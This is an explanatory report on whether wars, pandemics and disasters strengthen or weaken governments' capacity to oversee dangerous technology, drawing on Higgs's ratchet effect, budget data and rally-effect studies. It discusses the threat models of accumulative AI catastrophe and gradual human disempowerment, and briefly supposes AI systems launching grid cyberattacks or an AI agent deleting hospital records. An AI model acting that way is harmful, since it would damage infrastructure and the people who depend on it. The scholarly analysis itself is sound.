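# Whether crises expand or erode state capacity to govern dangerous technology

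## What the dispute is about and what state capacity means

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. Governments need it to license nuclear reactors, approve drugs or inspect chemical plants, since a ban on a dangerous product does little good unless somebody can find the product and take it off the market. Wars, pandemics, financial crashes and industrial disasters all change state capacity, but scholars disagree about whether they expand or erode it. Some describe governments that come out of a crisis with new agencies and wider powers, while others describe exhausted agencies and a public that no longer believes them.

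The disagreement now bears on arguments about artificial intelligence. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe accept that no single accident or attack need be fatal. They worry that a shock, meaning a sudden damaging event that society survives, could weaken the institutions that would otherwise correct a dangerous AI system, and that nobody would stop such a system when it came later. This report examines the first half of that argument, whether such a shock can leave society less able to notice and correct dangerous AI.

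A shock that "leaves society standing" can still be enormous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end civilisation, classifies a catastrophe as less than existential if people survive, keep some control over their future, and can preserve or restore enough capacity for a viable civilisation, even one whose institutions look nothing like today's. Both world wars were shocks by that standard.

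### The accumulative hypothesis

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), is the clearest academic statement of the worry. It contrasts the decisive hypothesis, in which one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, kills humanity or permanently cripples it, with the accumulative hypothesis. In the latter, smaller disruptions accumulate, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

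The mechanism has four steps. First, several AI systems each do limited damage in different places. Second, the damage spreads along particular connections between parts of the economy, the political system and the military, without reaching everything at once. Third, disruptions from separate sources meet and amplify one another. In the fourth step, which is the one that concerns governments, the system's "capacity for self-correction diminishes", so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability than to prompt a repair.

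Kasirzadeh gives an illustrative scenario set in 2040, after years of AI-made disinformation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and job losses. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People who have seen years of fabricated images and reports cannot work together to restore order, and governments facing emergencies at home fail to coordinate with each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

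This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh says that such feedback models have yet to be checked against historical data. Her main historical comparison answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without finishing off humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but little evidence on whether governments emerged less able to handle the next emergency. Her own diagram leaves room for doubt about this, because the line of accumulating risk zigzags, dipping for local recoveries, while the overall trend runs towards fragility. History can help settle whether real recoveries repeatedly fall short in this way.

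Banking is a real example of a system that weakened without anyone noticing. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who applies the accumulative hypothesis in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that banks held less and less cash in reserve during decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another bank, so the shortages caused no failures that would have led to stricter rules. Past a certain point, the system could no longer absorb a shock. Kasirzadeh's account would predict these events up to the crash, but it fits the aftermath less well, because central banks responded by making stress tests an important tool. Supervisors learned to look for the fragility they had missed by using these tests to estimate how a bank's holdings would fare under a sudden change in financial conditions.

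### The case that shocks strengthen government

Petr Jedlička (2026) makes the most direct criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He criticises Kasirzadeh and the related thesis of Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. He argues that both accounts consider only feedback that reinforces risk and leave out the feedback that would slow it down, in which people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who struck in 2023 for rules on AI.

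The criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who draws local recoveries and mentions a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the process. The two authors seem to differ mainly over how long the resistance lasts. Jedlička's examples also don't fully support the counter-case. He concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and a riot shows only that people object to a technology, not that a government can act on the objection.

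The strongest form of the counter-argument is that disasters can make governments better able to regulate. Before a disaster, a regulator has trouble getting money and legal powers because the harm is hypothetical and the companies that would pay for regulation are well organised. Afterwards, legislators can pass rules they had refused for years, and a frightened public accepts them. Some of the new powers then stay in place, a pattern that the economic historian Robert Higgs described as a ratchet. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add in *AI Survival Stories* that AI accidents could serve as warning shots and help governments agree on a ban. If this is right, each shock leaves the government somewhat better equipped for the next, and a world that has had several moderate AI accidents could be safer than one that has had none.

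### Two kinds of state power

The two sides often mean different things when they call a government strong. The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two of these meanings. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory.

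Mann's illustration is the Red Queen from *Alice*, who can shout "off with his head" and have her wish granted, provided the victim is within reach. A Chinese emperor in principle owned all of China, but he had trouble getting at anyone out of sight. A modern democracy is the reverse. Its leaders cannot seize a citizen's house on a whim, yet it can tax wages at source, which no state could do before about 1850. Combining the two kinds of power gives four types of state:

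| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

The real cases fit only roughly. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some infrastructural power for despotic power, and he noted that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He also thought that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, greatly boosted by industrialisation, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no general trend.

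An emergency decree can raise a state's despotic power overnight, but it takes years to train an engineer who can tell from a reactor's records that something is wrong. Historians studying the same crisis could therefore reach opposite conclusions about state capacity, depending on whether they count decrees or engineers.

In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) base their measure of state capacity on infrastructural power and exclude despotic power, which they treat as a feature of political regimes. They distinguish the capacity to raise revenue, to use force and to administer, find that the three are closely related, and combine them into one yearly estimate for each country from 1960 to 2015. The estimate suits comparisons between countries but is too coarse to assess a single regulator, because a nuclear inspectorate could lose half its engineers and the national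 figure would barely change.

### The six components

For an agency that oversees a dangerous technology, state capacity has six components. Three of them, money, people and information, are the resources from which Lindvall and Teorell derive state power in *State Capacity as Power* (2016). Legal authority is a separate component because a government can have the authority without the means to use it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes states that have formal authority over digital systems but lack the technical ability to exercise it, a problem that is often worse in poorer countries, where the systems run on infrastructure the state does not control.

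Public acceptance matters because, as *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, states need citizens to participate willingly in what the state does, as well as to vote. Independence is the most debatable entry on the list, since Hanson and Sigman would treat state autonomy as a separate subject. It belongs there because an agency cannot correct a dangerous product if a minister can suppress its findings, however good its staff are.

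| Component | What it means for a regulator | What an observer could track |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | It may inspect, demand changes and halt a product | Powers in force, with their expiry dates |
| Expert staff | Its people understand the technology | Number of specialists and their years of experience |
| Access to information | It learns what companies know about their products | Reporting duties, inspections, incident files |
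| Money | It can pay for staff, tests and lawsuits | Budget after inflation |
| Independence | Politicians and companies cannot dictate its findings | Dismissal rules, overruled decisions |
| Public acceptance | People and companies comply without constant force | Surveys of trust, compliance rates |

A crisis can push the parts of state capacity in different directions, as an invented example shows. A country has a chemical safety agency with forty inspectors, each of whom visits ten plants a year. A plant explodes and kills two hundred people. Within a month the legislature doubles the agency's budget and lets it close any plant in the country. Chemical companies, now worried about safety, hire fifteen of the inspectors at twice the salary. A year later the agency has more legal authority and more money than before, but its inspections have fallen from 400 a year to 250. The explosion will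 have made the agency stronger if it can recruit and train replacements; otherwise it will have broader powers but inspect fewer plants.

According to Xuechen Niu's *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), the emperors of Tang China needed to get military orders to regional commanders quickly after the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century. The regular civil service was thorough but slow, so they sent the orders through palace eunuchs. The eunuchs began as messengers and later decided which reports reached the emperor first. The court gained speed but lost control over its own information. Niu quotes an official history that says the eunuchs' office eventually became more powerful than the chancellor.

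### Three kinds of shock

Shocks also differ in what they reveal about the technology, which affects whom people blame and which agency gets funding. In an accident, the technology causes harm that nobody intended, as when a reactor melts down or an AI agent deletes a hospital's records. The accident is direct evidence of danger. It also embarrasses the regulator that approved the product. After an inquiry, the regulator may gain new powers or be abolished.

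When someone uses the technology in an attack, much of the blame goes to the attacker. New money and powers may then go to the police, the armed forces and the intelligence services. These agencies gain capacity, but an office that tests AI models before release may gain none, and extra secrecy could even cut it off from information it used to receive.

An unrelated shock, such as a war or a financial crash, provides no evidence about the technology. It affects the regulator indirectly, through budget cuts, staff transfers and distracted ministers. The argument that crises expand state capacity looks weakest here, because a banking collapse gives legislators no particular reason to strengthen AI inspection. War is a less clear case, since governments at war often take broad powers over industry and could use some of them on AI companies.

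*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI hazards, also treats misuse and accidents separately. In practice, the two can be hard to distinguish. If criminals cause a blackout with a model that its developer released carelessly, the event could be called an attack or an accident. The public's view may matter more than an engineer's. Jedlička draws on an old sociological principle, that people respond to a situation as they interpret it, and says of layoffs that the true cause matters less than whom the public blames.

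### What a fair test requires

A fair test of either side's claim requires measuring state capacity before the crisis and again several years after it, and estimating what would have happened without the crisis. The first measurement helps avoid blaming the crisis for a weakness that already existed. The second is taken years later because a measurement during the crisis would include temporary powers and borrowed staff as well as lasting changes.

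Estimating what would have happened without the crisis is the hardest part, but it is necessary because infrastructural power has been growing for centuries. Many governments would have grown in the decade after a war even without the war. Suppose an agency has 100 inspectors and has been growing by 3% a year when a pandemic begins. If it employs 130 inspectors ten years later, it has grown, but by less than its earlier trend, which would have brought it to 134. Researchers can extend the earlier trend, or compare the agency with a similar one that the crisis did not affect. Both methods involve guesswork, because the trend might have changed anyway and a pandemic affects nearly every agency.

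Researchers can also misinterpret what they count. Hanson and Sigman warn against confusing a decision not to use a power with an inability to use it. If an agency stops fining companies after a crisis, it may have lost its lawyers, or it may have a new minister who dislikes fines. The next minister can resume fines at once, but a lost legal department takes years to rebuild.

Accident statistics are also an unreliable measure of state capacity. Niu compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that those with higher state capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Capable governments may prevent more failures, but Niu suspects that they also deal with failures internally before the public hears of them. A fall in recorded incidents after a crisis could therefore reflect better prevention or less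 public disclosure.

Finally, the ability to notice and correct dangerous AI depends on the companies as well as the government. An agency that doubles its technical staff in the five years after a crisis has more capacity in absolute terms. But it may catch a smaller share of dangerous systems if the companies it oversees release ten times as many systems in that time, each harder to examine than the last.

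## The ratchet effect: how emergency powers outlast emergencies

The ratchet effect is the claim that government grows in a crisis and shrinks only part of the way back afterwards. The fullest account is Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987, reissued 2012), a history of the US federal government from the depression of the 1890s to the 1980s. Higgs is a libertarian who regards most of this growth as a loss of freedom.

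In the encyclopedia entry *Government Growth*, Higgs distinguishes a government's size (its spending, taxes and employment), scope (the number of matters it tries to control) and power (its ability to apply force effectively). The three can grow at different times. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately expanded the federal government's scope and power, but its pensions had no major effect on federal spending for two decades.

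### The five stages

*Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*, a blog post by Eric Lanke (2014), quotes a passage in which Higgs plots the size of government through a single crisis as a line on a graph. The vertical axis shows the logarithm of an ideal index of government's size, so the line's slope is the rate of growth. The line passes through five stages: normality before the crisis, expansion, maturity, retrenchment, and a new normality. The crisis counts as a ratchet only if retrenchment stops above the level the old trend would have reached by then, and the line stays above that trend for a long time. If the line meets the old trend again, the crisis was only a temporary disturbance.

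Before the crisis, government is already growing slowly, for ordinary reasons such as industrialisation and the spread of the vote. People's beliefs about what government may do matter most at this stage. In the depression of 1893 to 1896, unemployment reached 18% and columns of jobless men marched on Washington to demand relief. President Grover Cleveland refused because he thought the Constitution left relief to local governments and private charity. He also resisted an income tax and kept the dollar tied to gold. Higgs concludes that a crisis does not enlarge government unless the prevailing ideology allows it. By 1916 educated opinion had moved a long way towards supporting federal action, and the government responded differently to the next emergency.

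Expansion began before the United States entered the First World War. The National Defense Act of 1916 let the president place compulsory orders with factories and seize any factory whose owner refused a "reasonable" price. A clause in that year's army budget let him take control of transport systems in wartime, and sixteen months later the government used it to take over the railroads.

Higgs argues that the government gave orders instead of buying what it needed because orders hide costs. In the first ten days after the declaration of war in 1917, the regular army enlisted 4,355 men, and by 24 April volunteers had filled only a sixth of the War Department's quota. The government could have raised soldiers' pay until enough men came forward, but taxpayers would then have seen the full cost of the war. Conscription shifted much of that cost to the conscripts, where it did not appear in any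 budget. Price controls and compulsory orders work in a similar way. The argument also helps explain why emergency powers persist, because a government needs legal authority to give orders, and that authority can remain in force after the spending has stopped.

During maturity the government stops growing, but its new powers become entrenched. Courts approve them, and the rulings become precedents. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld a law Congress had passed to prevent a national rail strike. The Court drew on that decision in 1934, when it let Minnesota give mortgage borrowers more time to pay. Companies also come to depend on the new arrangements. In the Second World War a hundred firms received two-thirds of the military contracts, and General Motors received 8%. Officials get better at administering the controls, and citizens notice that elections still take place and that the worst predictions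 about state control have not come true.

Retrenchment is real, and some of it is fast. The government returned the railroads to their owners in 1920, and it dismantled much of the machinery of economic control soon after 1945. But a good deal survived each time:

- **Statutes.** Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks in March 1933 under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to control trade with the enemy.
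- **Agencies.** Congress modelled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to struggling firms in the Depression, on a lending agency from the First World War. In 1940 it widened the corporation's powers so that it could finance producers of strategic materials.
- **Local rules.** New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War.

Higgs agrees that emergency programmes survive partly because officials and the people they serve fight to keep them, but he thinks this common explanation is inadequate. It does not explain changes in how judges read the Constitution, or why ambitious politicians so rarely win votes by attacking measures left over from a crisis.

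He therefore puts most weight on changed beliefs, which mark the new normality. Many Americans credited wartime planning with victory in the First World War, and later credited Roosevelt with ending the Depression. Many who had opposed big government in 1930 had come to support it by 1945, and in the Employment Act of 1946 the federal government accepted continuing responsibility for managing the economy. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, an essay for the Independent Institute, Higgs adds an example from Godfrey Hodgson's biography of Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war. Hodgson wrote that war service gave a generation of educated Americans "a taste for power, as opposed to business success". Many of them went on to run American foreign and defence policy during the Cold War.

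### How much of the wartime increase remained

An older theory explains persistence through taxes. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman (1961) studied British public spending and saw a series of plateaus separated by peaks during war and preparation for war. As Durevall and Henrekson (2010) summarise the reasoning in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, governments in peacetime would like to spend more than voters will let them raise. A war makes people accept taxes they would earlier have refused, and they continue to tolerate them when it ends, so the government can pay for programmes it already wanted. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect. Their theory requires people to tolerate higher taxes, but not to change their beliefs about the proper role of government. Wars also push governments to invest in tax collection.

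American budget figures give an idea of the amounts involved. *Federal spending as a percent of GDP*, a table from the Office of Senator Ron Johnson, divides the budget office's record of federal spending by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. The retained share is the part of the wartime increase that was still there later:

retained share = (level after − level before) ÷ (peak − level before)

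For the First World War, with 1916 as the starting point and 1929 as the end, the calculation is (3.02 − 1.44) ÷ (23.61 − 1.44), or about 7%. Other end years give very different answers:

| War | Before | Peak | End year | Level in end year | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 1.44% (1916) | 23.61% (1919) | 1920 | 7.19% | 26% |
| | | | 1922 | 4.48% | 14% |
| | | | 1929 | 3.02% | 7% |
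| Second World War | 9.34% (1940) | 41.57% (1945) | 1948 | 11.06% | 5% |
| | | | 1950 | 14.49% | 16% |
| | | | 1953 | 20.06% | 33% |

After the First World War, the retained share fell over time. Even a share of 7% left federal spending in 1929 twice as large, relative to the economy, as in 1916, because the wartime peak was so high. Little of the difference was new peacetime activity, and much of it paid for the costs of the war. According to the *Introduction to the Historical Tables*, a guide to the official budget data, 71% of federal spending in 1929 went to defence, veterans' benefits and interest. Debt held by the public had grown from under $3 billion in 1917 to $16 billion in 1930.

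After the Second World War, the retained share of the wartime spending increase rose with time, mainly because of the Cold War. A simple ratchet would not produce that rise. Almost the whole increase had gone by 1948, but in 1953, after three years of American fighting in Korea, the retained share was a third. Spending then fell, but the *Introduction to the Historical Tables* puts it at between 16.1% and 18.3% of GDP from the end of the Korean War until the escalation in Vietnam, well above the level of 1940. The spending figures cannot settle whether the Second World War should get credit for this. A critic of Higgs can attribute the higher spending to a new conflict. Higgs would answer that the Cold War belongs to the same run of emergencies, and that the country entered it with a tax system, a defence industry and a set of officials left over from the last one.

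The starting year also matters, because the Depression had already tripled the federal share of the economy by 1940. Measured from 1929, before either crisis, the retained share in 1948 is 21% instead of 5%. The choice of data matters much less. The FRED series *Federal Net Outlays as Percent of Gross Domestic Product* gives 5%, 16% and 33% for 1948, 1950 and 1953, again with 1940 as the starting point and with 1944, the highest year in that series, as the peak.

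Far more of the wartime increase in taxes lasted than of the increase in spending. Federal receipts averaged about 5% of GDP in the 1930s, reached 20.5% in 1944 and were still 14.2% in 1950, so about 59% of the increase remained. For spending, 16% of the increase remained in 1950. This gap fits Peacock and Wiseman well, since the war seems to have permanently raised the government's income even though it stopped spending at wartime rates. It isn't proof, because the Cold War had started by 1950 and gave Congress another reason to keep taxes up.

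### Statistical tests

One country's experience of two wars is too little evidence to tell whether the ratchet is a general rule. Durevall and Henrekson looked for it in much longer records, covering Sweden from 1800 to 2006 and the United Kingdom from 1830 to 2006. They compared it with Wagner's law, the nineteenth-century idea that the public sector takes a growing share of the economy as a country gets richer. If rising income alone explains the growth of government, crises played a smaller part in it.

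They first used cointegration analysis, allowing for sudden breaks, to test whether public spending as a share of GDP and income per person moved together over the long run. The two moved together from about 1860 to 1913 and again from 1920 to the mid-1970s, although the Swedish evidence for the earlier period is weak. Before 1860, the spending share fell as incomes rose. After the mid-1970s, the link reappears only when the analysis includes the number of children and old people relative to working-age adults.

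Durevall and Henrekson next tested a version of the ratchet driven by ordinary recessions, in which government's share of the economy rises in bad years and falls by less in good ones. Suppose income 1% below trend raises the spending share by 1%, while income 1% above trend lowers it by only 0.4%. Each full cycle would then leave the share about 0.6% higher, and after many cycles government would be much larger without anyone having planned it. They estimated the two responses separately for several periods and tested whether they differed.

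The difference was never statistically significant for Sweden. It was significant for Britain between the wars, but the sample is small. The asymmetry was clearest in Britain after 1948, where it accounted for close to ten percentage points of growth in the spending share by 1984, about 70% of the total. Even this was not a ratchet in the intended sense, because it came from spending that rose quickly in good times. The paper concluded that there was "no consistent evidence of a ratchet effect in either country".

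This is strong evidence against the idea that government grows mainly because of recessions, but weaker evidence about wars. The statistical models leave out the First World War and correct for the Second as an outlier, although these were the two largest emergencies in the record. For the wars, Durevall and Henrekson rely on graphs that compare each year's spending share with its previous peak. The graphs show a lasting upward step in both countries after the First World War. After the Second, they show one in Britain only if the underlying upward trend is ignored, and in Sweden the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s would have hidden any step. Sweden's later peaks, in 1982 and 1993, both coincided with economic crises, and the spending share fell after each.

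Higgs objects to this treatment of crises as outliers. He says the long run is only a series of short runs, and people who have lived through a war behave differently afterwards. Durevall and Henrekson report that one American study that keeps the shocks in, Goff (1998), used data from 1889 to 1995 and found that shocks to government spending had lasting effects, especially after 1930. But they point out that persistence alone does not make government grow. If downward shocks last as long as upward ones, the two cancel out unless the upward ones are larger or more frequent.

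### Sweden and the limits of spending data

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known objection to Higgs, using Sweden as his example. Sweden fought in neither world war and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Cowen added that many Western countries were already moving toward larger government before 1914, and that government grew quickly in the 1970s after a prosperous and relatively calm decade.

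Bryan Caplan, an economist who had believed Higgs until he read this, later looked up the Swedish budget. He reported on Econlib (2014) that government's share of national income rose by 25 percentage points in neutral Sweden during the Second World War, compared with 35 in the United States. Sweden had therefore been through the crisis without fighting in the war. Cowen replied in the comments that this weakened Higgs's case, because Swedish spending later returned to its long-run trend. Caplan answered that the trend itself had steepened in the 1930s. Another reader remarked that the answer depends on the year in which the trend line starts.

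A table in Higgs's own encyclopedia entry supports part of Cowen's case:

| Government spending as a share of GDP | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 10.4% | 10.9% | 16.5% | 31.0% | 60.1% |
| United Kingdom | 12.7% | 26.2% | 30.0% | 32.2% | 43.0% |

Britain's share doubled across the First World War while Sweden's hardly moved, as Higgs would expect. But Sweden had caught up with Britain by 1960 and then nearly doubled its share in twenty years of peace, so a country can get a large government without fighting a major war. This is consistent with Higgs's account, which describes crises as bursts on top of a century-long upward trend. Cowen's example shows that a crisis can bring forward growth that would have come anyway, in which case the ratchet affects the timing more than the final size.

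Higgs joined the same online discussion, mostly to complain that people were judging a book they had not read. His fuller reply to economists is that they test the wrong thing, because his theory was never about government spending alone. A reviewer quotes him as saying, "Authority comes first: no authority, then no taxing, spending, or employment." A change in scope or power may not show up in a budget for decades, as with Social Security. Some changes never do, such as an order that factories fit safety equipment at their owners' expense.

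The reply is reasonable, and it suits the study of regulators, who spend little compared with the industries they control. It also makes the theory harder to refute. Higgs traces particular laws and agencies from one crisis to the next and shows convincingly that some emergency powers last. But he selects powers that lasted, so his examples can't show how common that is. A better test would list every power a government took during a crisis and count how many were still in force ten or twenty years later. The list would include rationing and most price controls as well as the rent controls.

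Warren Samuels, an economist who studied how law shapes markets, argued that a particular ideological view of law and the economy drives Higgs's explanation, that this view misjudges how much economic life already rests on command and control, and that Higgs deals poorly with alternative explanations. This criticism affects how to interpret the 1890s, when, according to Higgs, Cleveland's government stayed small because it refused relief and kept out of private business. The same government intervened forcefully against strikers in Chicago in 1894, which Higgs considers consistent because protecting property and public order was part of the limited government Cleveland believed in. Someone who counts any use of state force in the economy would say the government exercised a great deal of power in that crisis, on the employers' side.

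Samuels's criticism weakens Higgs's measure of growth more than his account of persistence. Whether conscription replaced a free market or merely changed whom the law favoured, Congress authorised it, the Supreme Court upheld it, and Congress brought it back in 1940 and 1948. The complaint about alternative explanations seems less fair to Higgs's later writing, which discusses industrialisation, wider voting rights and the organisation of interest groups at some length.

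### Authority and competence

On the last page of *Crisis and Leviathan*, Higgs predicts that governments will almost certainly gain new powers in future crises, a prospect he calls "deeply disheartening". He explains why authority persists but does not try to show that the agencies holding it become any better at their work, so his prediction alone gives little reason for optimism about a government's ability to control a dangerous technology. Of the six components of state capacity, his evidence covers legal authority, money and, through changed beliefs, public acceptance. He provides much less evidence on whether an agency has expert staff, good information or independence.

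Higgs's account of military purchasing in the Second World War shows that a government can grow much larger without becoming much more competent. Congress spent more than $300 billion on war goods and services between 1941 and 1945, and the purchasing agencies had almost no budget limit. Higgs writes that they wasted much of the money, but spent so much that they achieved great things anyway. A regulator can seldom make up for poor judgement by spending more.

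Whether emergency powers last also depends on whether people think they worked. Higgs believes that the New Deal failed to end the Depression and that the public kept its programmes because it wrongly credited them with ending it. Many economists think better of the New Deal, but his argument is a problem for optimists about crises, because voters who judge an emergency measure by whether the emergency ended may keep useless powers and give up useful ones.

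Higgs's book gives some evidence that competence can carry over too. Officials gained managerial experience in the New Deal, and Higgs thinks this helped the government set up economic controls faster in the Second World War. That war began within a decade of the New Deal, when many of the same people were still in government. After a longer gap, an emergency statute would still be in force, but most of the officials who knew how to use it would have retired, and a later Congress could have cut the responsible agency's staff without repealing the law.

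## How a shared threat builds support for stronger government

Congress could pass the emergency laws that Higgs describes because most Americans, frightened by a war or a depression, were willing to accept them. Optimists about crises think that a threat unites the public behind its leaders, and that the government can use this support to build courts, tax offices and inspectorates, which outlast the threat and are more useful than a statute. Political scientists have used opinion polls to measure this unity since the 1970s, and economists have searched the history of war and taxation for lasting investment in such institutions.

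### The rally effect

The rally effect is a short-lived rise in public support for leaders or institutions when a country faces a sudden threat. The political scientist John Mueller introduced the idea in 1970 in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson*, which used Gallup polls on presidential approval. *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson 2003) quotes the definition from his later book. The event must be international, involve the United States "and particularly the president directly", and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused", so a recession would not qualify. A failure could qualify, since Mueller found that the public reacted to good and bad international news in about the same way, and his list included the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

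The attacks of 11 September 2001 produced the largest rally on record. George W. Bush's approval rating was 51% on 10 September, 86% on 15 September and 90% a week later. Trust in government also rose, even though intelligence and security agencies had failed to prevent the attacks. The share of Americans who said they trusted the federal government to do what was right "just about always" or "most of the time" went from 30% in March 2001 to 64% two weeks after the attacks.

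The two measures fell at different speeds. Bush's approval took nearly six months to drop to 80%. Trust fell to 49% by December, held steady until April 2002, and then lost another 13 points by July. The retained share, which the previous section calculated for wartime budgets, shows the difference:

| | Before | Peak | Later level | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of Bush | 51% (10 September 2001) | 90% (22 September 2001) | 68% (November 2002) | 44% |
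| Trust in government | 30% (March 2001) | 64% (late September 2001) | 36% (July 2002) | 18% |

An ABC News poll from January 2002 helps explain why trust was so fragile. Among people asked how far they trusted the government on national security and the war on terrorism, 69% gave trusting answers. Only 38% did among those asked instead about the economy, health care, Social Security and education. Hetherington and Nelson conclude that people judged the government for a time by its handling of the crisis and then went back to their usual criteria. If they are right, a rally after a terrorist attack helps the agencies that deal with the threat but does little for the rest of the government, such as the inspectors of chemical plants.

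Most rallies are also much smaller than the one in 2001. *Bush Job Approval Reflects Record "Rally" Effect* (Moore 2001) lists the fifteen earlier times since 1941 that a president's Gallup approval rating rose by ten points or more. Franklin Roosevelt's rating was already 72% when it rose 12 points after Pearl Harbor, and John Kennedy's rose 13 points after the Cuban missile crisis. The median rally lasted 16 weeks and the longest 41, although Gallup polled too rarely in the early decades for those durations to be reliable. Two of the fifteen came during Bill Clinton's personal scandal and impeachment, so a jump in approval doesn't always mean that people feel threatened from abroad.

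### Patriotism and the silence of the opposition

Many scholars attribute rallies to patriotism. An American president is a national symbol as well as a politician, and people who feel the country is under attack support him as a way of supporting the country. The political scientist Richard Brody thought this explanation too vague. He pointed out that North Korea's seizure of an American ship, the *Pueblo*, produced no rally in 1968, while the seizure of another ship, the *Mayaguez*, produced one in 1975. Brody argued that rallies depend on opposition politicians, especially in Congress. If they keep quiet or offer cautious support, journalists have no criticism to report, and the public concludes that the president is doing his job.

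Hetherington and Nelson answer that President Ford sent marines to rescue the *Mayaguez*, whereas President Johnson left the *Pueblo* in captivity, which gave patriotic Americans little to celebrate. They also suspect that Brody has reversed cause and effect, because politicians may withhold criticism when they see that the public has already rallied. John Connally, a Republican presidential candidate, criticised Jimmy Carter the day after Iranians took American hostages in 1979. The public reacted with such hostility that Connally changed his position and called on everyone to rally behind the president. Democratic leaders in Congress similarly retreated after attacking Ronald Reagan's invasion of Grenada.

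One view is that patriotism starts a rally in support for a president, and the opposition's behaviour largely decides how long it lasts. In 2002 the Democrats criticised Bush over energy policy, corporate scandals and the economy, but most of their leaders supported his conduct of the war on terrorism. His approval among Democratic voters rose from 28% a month before the September 11 attacks to 84%, then fell to 45% by October 2002. This fits the theory, but one rally cannot prove it, because the shock of the attacks was also fading over those months.

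If patriotism is enough to build support for government, almost any sudden threat could strengthen it. But if the opposition has to cooperate, a disaster will unite the country only when party leaders cannot easily use it against one another. An industrial accident at a plant that the government had just declared safe would probably not unite the country, because the opposition could easily blame the government.

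Crises often fail to rally public support for leaders. Brody extended Mueller's list of events to the Reagan years and found rallies after more than three-quarters of 45 military interventions, major diplomatic actions and dramatic technological developments. But approval was as likely to fall as to rise after summits with the Soviet Union and after major developments in wars already under way. In *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*, Nägel, Nivette and Czymara found little sign of rallies after jihadist attacks in Europe. The rally after September 2001 is the most famous because it was so unusual, which makes it a poor guide to the next shock.

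### The COVID-19 rally

The pandemic let researchers study the same shock in many countries at once. *COVID-19 rally effect* (2020), UNC-Chapel Hill's account of a study by its researchers, reports that national leaders gained 14 points of approval on average in the early months. American state governors gained 15 to 20 points, and the president gained only modestly.

*The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) uses a survey that was under way in 15 western European countries when the pandemic arrived. Seven of the countries began a national lockdown during the survey, between 13 and 24 March. Because the survey firm sent its invitations in batches, some people answered just before their country's lockdown and others just after. The two groups were very similar in age, education and interest in politics, so any sudden change in the answers would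 probably come from the lockdown.

Bol and colleagues found that support for the party of the prime minister or president was about 4 percentage points higher after the lockdown began. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy rose by about 3% of the length of their scales. These effects are small. On the survey's trust scale of 0 to 4, 3% is about an eighth of a point. Closing schools or workplaces had no effect. Support also did not rise with the number of deaths, although it should have if fear of the disease were driving it. Bol and colleagues concluded that people understood why lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments that imposed them.

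Dominik Schraff, a political scientist, disagreed in *Political trust during the Covid‐19 pandemic* (2021). He used a Dutch household survey from the same month and found that trust had already been rising before the lockdown. He argued that fast-rising case numbers had frightened people into clinging to existing institutions "as a lifebuoy", without evaluating them as they normally would. Bol and colleagues did adjust for deaths and for a steady trend over time. But the seven lockdowns all came within eleven days, while infections were surging, so it is hard to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of fear.

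Both sides may be partly right, each about a different stage of the crisis. *Who rallies around the flag* (Hegewald and Schraff, 2022) used a Dutch panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, and found that the early response was mainly emotional, while the later response depended more on how well the government performed. This matters for state capacity because a government can gain support from fear without being competent, and that support can disappear with the fear. When support depends on performance, a government has a reason to build agencies that work, though it can also lose support by performing badly.

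The rally depended on politics as well as on the virus. *Rally 'round the Flag* (2021), a comparison of Austria and France, found a strong but brief rally in Austria, where trust was closely linked to the health risks people perceived. In France there was no rally, and opinion divided along party lines. The University of Oldenburg's *How the Covid-19 pandemic has affected political trust*, which draws on a long-running panel in Germany, reports that trust in political institutions surged in the first year and then declined considerably. Trust in the police and in newspapers also fell, and took until the spring of 2023 to recover. Epidemics can also reduce trust for longer, as a later section discusses.

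### A model of investment in state capacity

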